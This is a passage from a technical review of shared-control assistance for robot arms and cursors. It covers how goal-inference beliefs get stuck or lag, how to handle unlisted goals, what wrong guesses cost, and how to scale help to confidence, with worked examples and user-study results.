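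The forecasting robot completed 15.5 tasks on average, against 12.7 for the reactive one. It stopped to replan less often, 0.20 times per task against 0.41, but revised its path while moving more often, 2.66 times per task against 0.49. Both robots kept tracking people, so the gain came from the forecast, which gave the arm time to steer around people instead of halting. The software predicted where the person's body would be, not which object they wanted, so the trial doesn't directly test averaging over goals. Basei and colleagues call the trial preliminary, and they had advised participants to limit their movements in front of the robot.

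Tracking where people are without predicting where they will go can be nearly useless when they move around a lot. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot that chose its next job by the operator's current position did not differ significantly from one that chose at random, because the operator soon moved on. A planner that considered only the next job did about as well as one that searched further ahead, partly because the jobs barely affected each other. Under that condition, one-step methods such as hindsight optimization also lose the least by not planning further ahead.

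People may also value a robot's help when it saves no time. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani et al., 2026), 18 people built a seven-layer colored tower from memory, with some of the blocks out of reach. They worked alone, with a mobile robot that helped on request, or with one that brought blocks and pointed out errors unasked. The job took longer with a robot's help, but 67% preferred the robot that acted unasked and 78% judged it the most useful. If people feel the same way about a robot that shares their table, the hedging robot's extra five seconds may matter less to them than whether it gets in their way.

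## Wrong guesses, changed goals and the cost of recovery

The robots that did well at a shared table kept checking their guess about the person's goal and dropped it when the person moved another way. This works only if the robot's belief can still change. The belief can get stuck when the robot counts its own motion as evidence, when old evidence outweighs new evidence, or when the person's goal isn't among those the robot considers. Hedging doesn't prevent these problems, because a hedging assistant takes its belief as given. Once nearly all the probability is on one goal, the assistant acts much as if it had committed to that goal.

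### Evidence that comes from the robot itself

Suppose the two cups from the earlier example are on a grid of 10 cm squares, and the software scores each goal by the detour in the robot hand's whole path, as in the earlier fork example. The assistant gives cup A a probability of 0.6 and drives straight at it while the person's hand is off the joystick. After 50 cm, the path is still the shortest way to A but a 14 cm detour for someone who wanted B, so the probability of A has risen to 0.86. After 80 cm it is 0.98, even though the person has supplied no evidence. A hedging robot that also treated its own motion as evidence would become confident in A more slowly, because it first moves almost straight between the cups.

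Javdani and colleagues break this loop by updating the belief only from the joystick, but the robot's help can still affect the belief indirectly. People change how they steer when the arm moves by itself. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, list this closed loop between prediction and user behavior as an open challenge. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched for situations in which the published code for hindsight optimization fails and found that the arm's position matters too.

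Each scenario put two or three bottles on a table and simulated a user steering an arm toward one of them along a straight line, with sideways errors of up to 5 cm at each of five points. A search program called MAP-Elites sorted the scenarios by how far apart the bottles were and how badly the user steered. It kept the slowest scenario of each kind, with each run limited to ten seconds, and made small changes to those to find new ones. After 10,000 scenarios, it had found examples of 57% to 63% of the possible combinations of bottle spacing and steering error, compared with 22% to 48% for random sampling.

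Predictably, the arm went to the wrong bottle when the bottles were close together and the user steered badly. But it also failed with nearly perfect steering if one bottle stood directly behind the other. It reached the front bottle first and stopped there, although the simulated user kept steering toward the rear one.

The cause was the cost function, whose value falls near a target. The software also uses this cost to predict the goal, so when the arm nears the front bottle, the low cost there concentrates the probability on that bottle. The robot's own approach therefore strengthens its guess, even though the software never treats the robot's motion as an input.

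Suppose the bottles are 10 cm apart, the robot's help fades only within 4 cm of a bottle, and its belief in the front one is 0.9. When the hand is 4 cm past the front bottle, the robot pulls it back toward that bottle at 0.9 of full strength and forward toward the rear one at 0.1. The person has to push with more than 0.8 of the robot's full strength to move the hand forward. The simulated user's pushes weakened as the hand neared each point on the path, so they could not overcome the robot's pull.

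Fontaine and Nikolaidis confirmed that pushing as hard as possible would free the arm, so a real user could always reach the right bottle eventually, but only by working against the robot. They also confirmed that removing the shrinking part of the cost function sent the arm to the right bottle in both kinds of failure. As a less drastic fix, they suggest setting the fading distance in proportion to the gap between the objects. They reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a real joystick. Searching for failures doesn't show how often they would happen in ordinary use, but two bottles in a line is not an unusual arrangement.

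### Old evidence that takes too long to undo

A belief based only on the person's own inputs can also be slow to change when the person's goal does. In the example of the two bites of food, the person pushes the right way seven times in ten. Each push toward A multiplies the odds of A against B by 7/3, so ten pushes raise them from even to about 4,800 to 1. If the person then decides on B, each push toward B divides the odds by 7/3, so it takes ten pushes to return to even. The robot works against the person for most of that time. After five pushes toward B, its belief in A is still 0.99.

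Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, show that this follows from the structure of expected-cost assistance. They treat the assistant as a machine the person operates and analyze how hard it is to control. The assistant's internal state is the logarithm of each goal's probability. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, which amounts to adding their logarithms, so the state is a running total of the evidence from every input so far. Control engineers call such a system an integrator. A steady input raises the total without limit. Before the assistant responds to a change of goal, the person must put in effort proportional to what they put into the old one, so the lag has no upper bound. The lag would never matter if the goal never changed, as Javdani and colleagues assumed.

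Aronson and Short propose a leak:

new total = k × old total + evidence from the latest input,

where k lies between 0 and 1. At k = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at k = 0 only the latest input counts. Fu and colleagues' cap of 0.95 and Jain and Argall's assumption of a 10% chance of a switch at every step, both described earlier, also limit the total. The table gives the number of pushes toward B that it takes before A is no longer the more probable goal, if the person has first pushed toward A 3, 10 or 30 times.

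| Pushes toward A | Ordinary updating | Cap at 0.95 | Leak with k = 0.8 | 10% chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

With the cap, the odds never exceed 19 to 1. Three pushes toward B lower the belief in A to 0.60, and a fourth lowers it to 0.39. This works only if the software caps the stored belief. If it caps only the number that sets the strength of the help and keeps the full total in memory, the person still needs ten pushes.

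An assistant that is quick to change its best guess also changes it by mistake. With a 10% chance of a switch, two mistaken pushes in a row are enough to reverse the guess, and a user who makes 30% of pushes by mistake will get both pushes in any given pair wrong 9% of the time. With the cap, reversing the guess takes four mistaken pushes in a row, which has a probability of less than 1%.

The leak also weakens the belief when the person's inputs favor no goal, which is another drawback. With k = 0.8, ten pushes toward A raise the belief in A to 0.98, and ten more straight ahead, which favor neither bite, lower it to 0.60. In the feeding study, a leak this strong would have erased most of the information from a person's earlier steering while they turned the fork. The assumed chance of a switch weakens the belief in the same way. The cap doesn't, which seems a good reason to prefer it for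 long movements that serve every goal. Aronson and Short leave testing the leak on people to future studies.

The ten-for-ten count is also right only if all inputs are equally informative. In the earlier example, three pushes 10 cm from the plate gave about as much evidence as eight from 40 cm, so a person who changes their mind late in a reach may get a quicker response than the count suggests.

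### Stopping where nobody wants to go

The belief can also settle between goals, and the arm's movement then depends on the cost function. Aronson and Short analyze movement through open space with a simple value function in which the pull toward each goal grows with distance. As in Hauser's squared-distance system, the hand then goes to the probability-weighted average of the goal positions.

Suppose three bites, A, B and C, lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of 20 cm. When they are equally likely, the robot's hand moves to the middle of the triangle and stops there, 11.5 cm from each bite. If the belief in A rises to 0.8 and B and C split the rest equally, the hand stops 3.5 cm short of A. It stays there until the belief changes, so if the person lets go of the joystick and waits for the robot to finish, the hand never reaches the bite.

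Javdani and colleagues' cost function works better here because its pull doesn't grow with distance. With three equally likely bites, the hand still comes to rest in the middle of the triangle. But once the belief in A passes about 0.46, with the rest split evenly, the hand settles within the fading distance of A. The hand can stop at an empty spot under more than one formula, but the formula determines how much certainty it takes to leave that spot.

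Once the hand has stopped at an empty spot, the robot could ask the person which goal they want, or wait a set time and then choose the goal it considers most likely. Asking interrupts the person, and choosing without asking brings back the risk of committing too early.

Aronson and Short also worked out where a person can make the hand go if the joystick affects only the belief. Outside the area enclosed by the goals (the triangle in the example), the assistance brings the hand toward that area whatever the person does. Inside it, the person can stop the hand anywhere but can never make it leave. Even this control is indirect, because the person has to push in ways that shift the probabilities until the average lands on the right spot. Aronson and Short compare this to driving a car whose speed can be changed only through the cruise control. More generally, the robot takes only actions that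 are best for some weighting of the goals, so with two cups ahead of it, no amount of pushing would make it back up to get around a glass.

This limit applies to assistance that doesn't pass on the person's command. In Javdani and colleagues' system, the arm adds the person's command to its assistance, so a strong enough command can move the hand anywhere. Aronson and Short suggest that indirect control may explain why users remain dissatisfied with assistance that makes them faster. This is plausible, but their paper is mathematical and has no user ratings to test it.

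People can work well through such an indirect control when the task suits it. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024), 24 people moved a spiked ball around a screen to pop drifting bubbles. The ball crossed the window in under a second, so steering it by hand was difficult. Players used the arrow keys without help, with their command and the software's averaged equally, or with the software in full control of the ball and the keys affecting only its estimate of which bubble they wanted. In the last version, they popped the most bubbles and pressed keys for the smallest share of the time. But players wanted to pop as many bubbles as possible, so they still scored points when the ball drifted toward the wrong one. A similar mistake would not help a person who wants one particular bite of food.

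Averaging two safe movements can also produce an unsafe one. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran their search on linear blending, they found cases in which the user steered safely around one side of an obstacle, the robot planned a safe path around the other, and the blend of the two hit the obstacle. Hindsight optimization avoided those collisions.

### A goal that is not on the list

When a new goal appeared partway through the bubble game, the software gave that bubble an equal share of the probability and reduced the others in proportion. If one of five bubbles had a probability of 0.95 and a sixth appeared, the new one got 0.17 and the leader dropped to 0.79, which also made the belief easier to change. This rule works only for new goals the software can see, so it doesn't help when a person starts doing something the designers never listed.

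Suppose the list contains only bites A and B, and the person is steering toward a cup somewhere else. The path so far would be a 40 cm detour for someone who wanted A and a 60 cm detour for someone who wanted B. On the same scale as before, the path is very unlikely under either goal, with scores of 0.018 for A and 0.0025 for B. Bayes' rule rescales the scores to add up to one, which gives A a probability of 0.88 and discards the fact that neither goal explains the path. A cap or a leak would lower that probability somewhat, but the assistant would still favor A because each new push fits B even worse than it fits A.

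Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated robot arm. They gave the software an ideal path to a goal it had no record of. The software's belief in one of its listed goals quickly rose to 1, and a rule that sets the robot's share of control from that belief would have taken all control from the person. They note that planners that average over the goals have the same problem.

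Their remedy is to measure how well each goal explains the person's steering before any rescaling. Zurek and colleagues estimate β, which the earlier examples treated as a fixed measure of the person's reliability, separately for each goal:

β = n / (2 × (λ + excess cost)),

where n is the number of time steps multiplied by the number of directions in which the robot can move, the excess cost is how much worse the path is than the best path to that goal, and λ is a small constant that keeps β from becoming too large. Because n grows with time, a long reach with a little clumsiness in it doesn't look like a missing goal. The person's share of control is 1/β for the likeliest goal, up to a maximum of 1.

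With n = 60 and λ left out, an excess cost of 5 gives β = 6, and the person keeps a sixth of the control. The person has half the control at an excess cost of 15 and all of it at 30 or more. If β is below a threshold for every goal on the list, the robot asks the person to demonstrate the task, learns a cost function from the demonstrations and adds it to the list.

Eleven people, mostly with technical backgrounds, tested this by controlling the simulated arm with a keyboard, because the pandemic ruled out a physical robot. They moved the arm to a listed goal, to an unlisted one, and to an unlisted place where they had to pour out a cup. Each person worked under three conditions: no help, blending toward the best guess, and the new method, CASA.

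For the listed goal, CASA needed fewer key presses than steering alone (p < 0.0001) and did no worse than blending. For the two unlisted tasks, it needed fewer key presses than blending (p = 0.0005), and people followed the path they were shown more closely (p = 0.005). CASA performed about as well as no help on these tasks, which was the aim, since the robot had nothing useful to offer. When the arm passed near a listed goal, blending took control and drove toward it, and people had to work against it.

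The smoothness measure, based on speed along the path, was misleading in the pouring task. Blending produced smoother motion than the other methods, but Zurek and colleagues explain that it had forced people to the wrong place, where they couldn't pour at all.

Although CASA gave people back control on the unlisted tasks, they rated it as poorly as the other methods until they had given it five demonstrations of each task. After that, they pressed fewer keys than when steering without help, and they rated it well for understanding what they wanted and for useful help. The study didn't test a hedging robot, but that probably matters little, because once the robot's belief in the wrong goal reaches 1, averaging over goals and committing to one lead to the same action.

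Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that an extremely erratic operator heading for a listed goal could look like someone doing a new task. The robot would then withdraw its help from a person who needs it badly. Fitting the expected level of error to each user, as Jain and Argall did, might reduce the problem. But neither CASA test included users with a tremor or an unfamiliar interface.

Another approach is to build the list of possible goals from what the robot sees. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses a camera to find regions a gripper could grasp, gives each a probability, and updates it as the hand moves. On recordings of a person steering a real arm through 20 steps of tasks such as making tea, the right object was among the candidates every time. The software reached a confident prediction after 3.7 seconds, on average 49.6 seconds before the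 first grasp.

Such a list can still omit the goal. The software fixes its candidates when it starts each prediction, so it would leave out an object that someone put on the table a moment later. The list also covers only things to grasp, so it would not include the pouring task in the CASA study. Kenny and colleagues replayed recordings and gave the operator no help, so they measured the predictions but not the effects of wrong ones.

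### How much a wrong guess costs

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) measured the cost of recovery most directly, in a test where the robot's command deliberately led toward the wrong object. *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) describes the test's design more fully.

Eight students steered the robot HERB with arm movements that a camera tracked. In half the trials, the researchers told the robot the goal. In the other half, the robot predicted that the goal was whichever of two objects was closer to the person's arm pose. This prediction was wrong at first and stayed wrong until the person's arm was closer to the right object. The researchers also varied whether the target was easy to reach or at the limit of what the interface allowed, and whether the help was timid or aggressive. Timid help increased with the robot's confidence but never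 took over completely, while aggressive help took control as soon as confidence passed a threshold. Each student did every combination once.

Dragan and Srinivasa found that an average trial took about 28 seconds and that a wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds. Since the robot predicted wrongly in half the trials, trials must have taken roughly 13 seconds when it was right and 43 when it was wrong. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones. Aggressive help took 19.4 seconds longer than timid help across all trials, but that figure depends on the researchers' choice to make the robot wrong half the time. When the robot was right and the task was hard, aggressive help was faster for every user.

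Wrong guesses had the largest negative effect when the robot acted on them aggressively. The effect was large even though the robot, HERB, was easy to correct. Its prediction depended only on the current position of the person's arm, so there was no old evidence to undo. HERB's motion also could not feed back into the prediction, because it did not move the person's arm. An assistant that accumulates evidence over time might take longer to recover, particularly if it also acted aggressively.

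The ratings correlated with the times at 0.66. Everyone preferred aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot was right, and people clearly preferred timid help when it was wrong. Opinions split on easy tasks when the robot was right, and some people chose the timid version, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. A few strongly disliked aggressive errors that had delayed them only slightly.

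Participants said they no longer trusted the aggressive version after seeing the robot go wrong. They also said they couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right. Measuring only time would miss these effects. The study is small, with eight people and one trial per combination. Both versions acted on a single best guess, so the study compares strong and weak help but not committing and hedging.

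People can often overcome help that is consistently wrong. In a second study by Aronson and Short, members of the public used a robot arm to pick up a cup while the assistance drove it toward goals unrelated to the cup. They still succeeded by learning how the arm moved and correcting for it. Success rate can therefore be a misleading measure of an assistant, since a robot that helps toward the wrong goal can still have a high success rate if the person does the extra work.

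### When people change their minds

The deliberate errors began at the start of a trial, but a correct guess can also become wrong when the person changes goals. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 12 people, nine of whom had a background in robotics. Participants used a game controller or a force-feedback stick to make a robot arm pick up one of three items of stationery. In some trials they kept to one item, and in others a sound cued them to switch when the arm crossed an invisible line. In the hardest trials they switched and then switched back.

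Participants did each kind of trial without help, with ordinary blending, and with blending plus a "guidance field". The field changes how the arm resists being moved, so that the person can feel which way the robot intends to go. While the robot's confidence is below a threshold, the arm resists least in the direction the robot favors. At half the threshold, pushing the opposite way meets three times as much resistance. Above the threshold, the arm guides the person instead, and this guidance is weakest when they push against it.

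Ordinary blending shortened the task compared with no help, but it didn't noticeably reduce disagreement, which is the more telling measure. Disagreement is one minus the average cosine similarity between the person's command and the robot's, so it is 0 if the two always point the same way and 1 if they are always at right angles. When people switched back and forth, disagreement was higher with blending than without help. The guidance field reduced disagreement significantly and shortened the task further. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the guidance field, one preferred blending, and one preferred no help.

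A high disagreement score means less without assistance, where the arm ignores the robot's command, than under blending, where the two commands compete for control of the arm. The scores therefore show that blending failed to bring the person's and the robot's commands into agreement when the goal changed, but they don't measure how many seconds each switch added. Sound prompts also made the switches abrupt and obvious to the person, whereas someone who is really undecided may steer vaguely for a while first.

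The software was designed to notice a change of goal. It compared the person's latest push with what the robot would do for each goal. This comparison responds quickly but picks up noise, and the software combined it with a smoother one over the last six steps. But it still multiplied the result into the previous belief, so old evidence could slow the response.

This blending system also partly hedged. The robot's own command was the sum of its commands for all three items, weighted by each item's probability, and the robot's share of control depended on the gap between the two highest probabilities. Averaging over goals didn't prevent the disagreement. The study had no version that blended toward the best guess alone, so it can't show whether committing would have made the switches worse.

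## Scaling the amount of help to the assistant's confidence

In Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 test, wrong guesses did the most harm when the robot acted on them aggressively. An assistant can reduce this harm without averaging over goals by keeping one best guess and helping only weakly until it is more confident, so that the user can easily override a mistake. The idea comes from office software, and recent robot systems apply it to very different degrees.

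### Doing less, but doing it correctly

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) lists 12 principles for software in which either the user or the program can start an action. The eighth is that a program unsure of the user's goal should offer a less precise service, preferring "doing less" but doing it correctly. The user then gets part of the way to the goal and has little to undo.

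Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied this idea in LookOut, a program that read e-mails and opened the user's calendar when a message seemed to be about a meeting. If the message gave a day and time, LookOut drafted the appointment. If it was vaguer, LookOut showed the most relevant week and let the user choose. Suppose a message proposes meeting "later in the week", and the program gives Wednesday a probability of 0.4 and Thursday and Friday 0.3 each. Opening Wednesday would be wrong 60% of the time. The week view shows all three days, so the user can choose the right one with about one click.

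The week view is a step that serves more than one possible goal, like moving forward when two cups lie ahead. Most of the robot systems below instead limit their help by choosing one goal and pushing gently toward it, though the push can still go the wrong way.

Horvitz also gave a rule for whether to act at all. Let G be the gain from acting when the user wants the service and H the harm from acting when they don't. Acting beats doing nothing when the probability that they want it exceeds

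H / (G + H).

With G at 0.6 and H at 1, the threshold is 0.625. A program that can also ask needs two thresholds. If asking gains 0.5 when the user wants the service and loses 0.3 when they don't, LookOut should leave the user alone when the probability that they want it is below 0.375, ask when it is between 0.375 and 0.875, and act when it is above 0.875.

A rule like this never recommends half-strength help. Suppose a robot takes a share α of the control, from 0 to 1. Full help saves 4 seconds if the guess is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, and partial help has proportionally smaller effects. The expected saving is 4α(2p − 1), where p is the belief in the best guess, so the robot should take all the control once p passes 0.5. Now suppose each further loss of control bothers the person more than the last, at a price worth 2α² seconds. The best share becomes

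α = 2p − 1,

which for two goals is the gap between their probabilities, Jain and Argall's measure of confidence. If wrong help loses 12 seconds instead of 4, the best share is 4p − 3. The robot then does nothing until p reaches 0.75 and takes only 0.36 of the control at 0.84.

Scaling help to confidence makes sense when people object more strongly to each additional loss of control. If they don't, the robot should wait and then commit fully.

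### Gentle help against a full takeover

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a system for a wheeled robot with two arms, switches directly from no help to full control. While the user steers, a vision-language model lists tasks that would make sense in the scene, and a second one picks the task the user seems to be steering toward. CASPER runs this second model several times in parallel and offers help only if enough of the answers agree. A voice then announces the suggestion, and the user presses a key to accept or refuse it. If the user accepts, the robot does the whole step alone, such as pouring pasta into a pan, and then hands back control.

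When Liu and colleagues removed the agreement check, the share of wrong predictions rose, regardless of how much steering input the model had received. Accuracy also improved with more steering input, up to about 100 time steps, the length they used in their user study. However, waiting for more input means the person has to steer unaided for longer before the robot offers any help.

Thirteen able-bodied people used the robot for three tasks of two to five steps. Two comparison methods used the same skill choice and execution software as CASPER and differed only in how they chose the target object. One picked targets by how close they were, and the other updated a Bayesian belief from the distance between the gripper and each target.

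| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| Target chosen by closeness | 40.3% | 248.0 s |
| Target chosen by Bayesian belief | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
| CASPER | 88.9% | 218.5 s |

The same takeover made people more successful than steering alone when the target guesses were good and much less successful when they were poor. In a separate test on recorded steering, distance-based methods selected a sweetener box as the place to pour pasta because the gripper had moved closer to it than to the pan. CASPER's users complained mostly about slowness and skills that failed partway. One said that a failed attempt sometimes left the robot in a position that made it harder to control.

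In 2026, Fu and colleagues tested CASPER against a new system that gives much gentler help. Twelve people used a joystick to steer a robot arm through household tasks with four methods: no help, CASPER, SAPS (which blends joystick input with a pretrained robot-control model) and the new system. The new system is a particle filter. It keeps a set of possible goals proposed by a language model, reweights them as evidence arrives and replaces them over time.

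The software asks the language model for many proposals at once, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and stops when

1 − (goals proposed only once) / (all proposals)

reaches 0.95. Suppose 20 proposals include "open the oven" 12 times, "pick up the sponge" 7 times and "push the microwave" once. The value is exactly 0.95, so the software stops, drops the microwave, and starts with a belief of 12/19, or 0.63, in the oven and 0.37 in the sponge. The joystick then updates those figures. The belief doesn't start even, so a plausible goal needs less steering to stand out, and an unusual one needs more.

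Help begins when the belief in one goal passes 0.8, with a blending weight of 0.1. Suppose the person pushes one way at 4 cm per second, and the robot guesses wrong and drives the opposite way at the same speed. At a weight of 0.1, the arm moves at 3.2 cm per second in the person's direction. At 0.7, the most that Jain and Argall's system allows, it would move at 1.6 cm per second in the robot's direction. The low weight reduces the effect of a wrong guess, but it also limits how much the robot can help when it guesses right. If the person lets go of the stick, the arm moves at a tenth of the speed the robot commands.

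The system's check for unlisted goals withholds help only when the person's input points more than 90 degrees away from the help for every listed goal. If one listed goal is on the left and another is on the right, almost any push is within 90 degrees of the help for one of them. The check can therefore miss an unlisted goal when the listed goals are spread out, and the user then depends on the low weight to limit unwanted help.

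On tasks for which the robot had ready-made skills, the gentle system succeeded more often and took less time than CASPER or SAPS. It also predicted goals more accurately than CASPER, which users said "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". SAPS received the goal in speech, so it did not have to predict it, but users said it often resisted their inputs, and eight of the 12 users ranked it last.

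Eleven people preferred the gentle system, and one preferred steering alone. With the gentle system, success and total time were about the same as with no help, but people spent less time working the joystick. In its own study, CASPER beat unaided steering on both success and total time. The tasks were different, but the pattern fits the arithmetic above, in which strong help gains more from a right guess and loses more from a wrong one.

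The preference for the gentle system over CASPER can't be attributed to its gentleness alone. The gentle system also read joystick directions, whereas CASPER judges scenes and movement, and it didn't stop to ask for confirmation and rewrote its skills after the user corrected them. There was no version of it with a stronger pull or a full takeover for comparison. Fu and colleagues also ran both systems on GPT-OSS-120B, whereas Liu and colleagues' original CASPER used GPT-4o to interpret camera images, so the version of CASPER tested may have guessed less accurately than the original.

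The gentle system reached 100% success by the third attempt on tasks for which it began with no skills, compared with about 67% for SAPS. But people did those tasks three times only with the gentle system, so their own practice may have contributed to the improvement.

### Letting help rise with confidence

Other systems give more help as they become more confident about the person's goal. The entropy-weighted controller of Genua and colleagues, described earlier, gradually shifts from following the person to taking nearly full control.

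The arm helped quickly in a test with six possible items, where the belief in one item reached 0.9 after an average of 2.6 seconds. If the rest of the belief is spread evenly over the other five, the robot's share at that point is 0.73.

| Measure, per item | Entropy-weighted | Help near a target known in advance | Help weighted by distance to all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to retrieve | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
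| Path length | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| "I felt I was in control", 1 to 7 | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

The middle column is the most informative because that controller knew the target and could never guess wrong. It lost time because it left the person to steer until the hand was close to the item. The entropy-weighted controller beat it by helping earlier, the same advantage hedging had over blending in the feeding study. The robot's average share of control was 0.68 with the entropy-weighted controller and 0.23 with the one that knew the target, yet people rated the two about equally on control, predictability and workload.

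The controllers also used different evidence. The entropy-weighted one used eye tracking as well as the arm's motion, and Genua and colleagues have not yet compared it with a version that ignores gaze. They tuned the settings of the controller in the last column but copied those of the controller in the middle column from its original paper. No version acted on the best guess and started helping equally early, so the trial shows the benefit of early help from good predictions but gives little evidence on whether entropy is the right way to set the amount of help.

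How quickly help should rise is a separate choice, and a steep rise can do harm. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, used a vision-language model to guess which instruction the person was carrying out, such as putting a cube in a bin, and a learned control program to move the arm. In one version, the robot's share of control was

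σ(5 × (p − 0.4) − d),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, p is the belief in the instruction, and d is the disagreement between the two commands, from 0 when they point the same way to 1 when they are opposite. The table applies three rules to two possible goals, with no disagreement.

| Belief in the likelier goal | Fu and colleagues | Genua and colleagues | Du and colleagues, belief only |
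|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

All three scale help to confidence, but one of them gives the robot most of the control even when its belief is evenly split. The disagreement term reduces the robot's share only slightly. At a belief of 0.9, the robot keeps a 0.82 share of control when the person pushes in exactly the opposite direction, which is enough to move the arm against them.

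Twelve people stacked blocks or moved them into bins, with 48 trials per method. They succeeded in 83% of trials when steering alone, 44% with the belief-only rule, and 10% with a fixed half share. Du and colleagues attribute the failures to the arm's control program, which was often unreliable even when the robot had identified the task. The robot's confidence about the person's goal doesn't measure its ability to carry out that goal.

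Their own method also estimates the robot's ability. The control program generates several possible movements for the same situation, and the software lowers a capability score between 0 and 1 if these movements vary widely or change speed abruptly. It then multiplies the belief by that score before applying the S-shaped rule. With a belief of 0.9 and a score of 0.4, the robot's share drops from 0.92 to 0.45, or to 0.23 if the person is pushing the opposite way. People using this method succeeded in 92% of trials.

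Because the score is never above 1, the new rule never gives the robot more control than the belief-only rule does. Some of the improvement may come from helping less, and the study didn't test a version with a low fixed share of control like that of Fu and colleagues. The new rule also beat unaided steering only narrowly, with 44 successes to 40, and everyone steered unaided first, so they had more practice by the time they used the assisted versions. Participants' ratings of the new rule and of unaided steering didn't differ significantly.

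### What BRACE's trials compare

BRACE learns how much to help instead of following a fixed formula. Farhadi and colleagues trained it by trial and error with simulated users, then had 12 people use a game controller to steer a cursor past obstacles to one of several targets. Each person did 72 trials in each of five conditions, for 4,320 recorded paths in total. In one condition, the users set the amount of help themselves. Two others used the competing systems DQN and IDA. DQN learns corrections from rewards without an explicit belief about goals, while IDA, developed by McMahan and colleagues, steps in only when its action is better than the person's.

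| Condition | Reached the target | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | 8.4 s |
| User sets the amount | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| DQN | 89.8% | 5.6 s |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.1 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.3 s |

BRACE also did best in a test with a simulated user and a simulated arm that had to place a cube in one of three similar-looking bins. It succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 74% for DQN and 68% for IDA. Another test, with a simulated two-joint arm, added noise to the steering but no uncertainty about the goal, so it isn't evidence about hedging.

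Comparisons with these rivals can't isolate what the full belief contributes, because none of the rivals is BRACE with its belief replaced by a best guess. They differ in how they learn, what they know about goals, and whether they blend or switch. Farhadi and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove or change one part of a system at a time.

| Version compared with full BRACE | What the change removes | Result |
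|---|---|---|
| Every goal always equally likely | All information about the goal | 7.4% lower success, 27% more time |
| Belief software frozen before the controller's training | Adjustment of the belief to improve the help | 81.5% success against 94.9% |
| "MAP" version in a maze with 15 goals | Unclear | Success lower by 1.1% when uncertainty was low, 4.3% when it was high and 13.1% with many targets |

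The first ablation shows that some information about the goal is better than none, but a best guess would also provide some. The second ablation still gives the controller a probability for every goal and changes only how the software learns those probabilities.

The baseline in the maze test is unclear. Appendix E reports gains over "MAP selection" without defining it. MAP normally means the best guess, but Appendix C uses "MAP baseline" for the frozen version, which passes its belief estimates to the controller. If "MAP selection" has its ordinary meaning, the maze test is the missing comparison and the most direct evidence in these trials that the full belief helps, with a gain that grows with uncertainty, as expected. If it has the meaning in Appendix C, the test shows the value of training the belief estimator and the controller together.

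BRACE's controller may not average over goals very much anyway. Its training reward favors help near the predicted target in proportion to the highest goal probability in the belief. It penalizes help when the cursor is far from every target, and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the robot's share of control. Considered alone, these terms favor no help far from the targets and, near the predicted target, a robot share of 0.83 times the highest probability.

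In the trials, the robot's average share rose from 0.28 to 0.74. Farhadi and colleagues present this as confirmation that help should grow with certainty, in line with their theorem. But a reward that penalizes early help will tend to produce a system that helps little early on. In the feeding study, an unsure robot could contribute most early in the task.

The interface highlighted the goal BRACE had inferred and showed how much help the robot was giving. Farhadi and colleagues credit the users' high satisfaction largely to this display, so the ratings don't measure the blending alone. The display may have improved performance too, since a person who sees the wrong target light up can correct the robot sooner. A few participants still preferred to steer alone.

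### When averaged help feels too strong

An assistant that hedges can also be overbearing. In *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) had 26 newcomers use arrow keys to drive a virtual robot around obstacles to a marked target, with other possible targets as distractors. Each person did 20 trials without assistance, 20 with HO+APF, and 20 with the new controller, RT-V2. HO is hindsight optimization, the approximation behind Javdani and colleagues' expected-cost assistance. APF is an artificial potential field, a standard method that pushes a robot away from obstacles as if they repelled it.

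Users described HO+APF's help as "too present" and "too aggressive". They said the robot sometimes ignored their commands and approached the target by routes they didn't want. Only one of the 26 liked it best, against 19 for RT-V2 and six for unaided steering. Users rated HO+APF significantly below unaided steering on control, ease, safety, usefulness and how well the robot did what they wanted. Its collision rate was 5.8%, almost the same as the 5.4% for unaided steering, so the low safety rating reflected how the robot behaved more than how often it crashed.

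The appendix shows what the label covers. The robot's velocity is

user's command + w × Σ_g b(g) × (direction to goal g) + push away from obstacles,

where w is a fixed strength and each direction has length 1. The middle term is the pull that expected-cost assistance produces far from its targets. The baseline therefore does average over the goals, but it differs from the 2017 robot-arm system in ways that could explain the complaints.

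In the arm system, the pull toward a target shrinks to zero over the last few centimetres. Here it keeps its full strength up to the target and reverses as soon as the robot crosses it. The robot could move at 3 metres per second and the controller updated 10 times a second, so the robot could travel 30 cm between corrections. That would make it swing back and forth over a target, and Song and colleagues did see it oscillate around distractors that were in front of the real target. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found a related failure with two bottles in a line.

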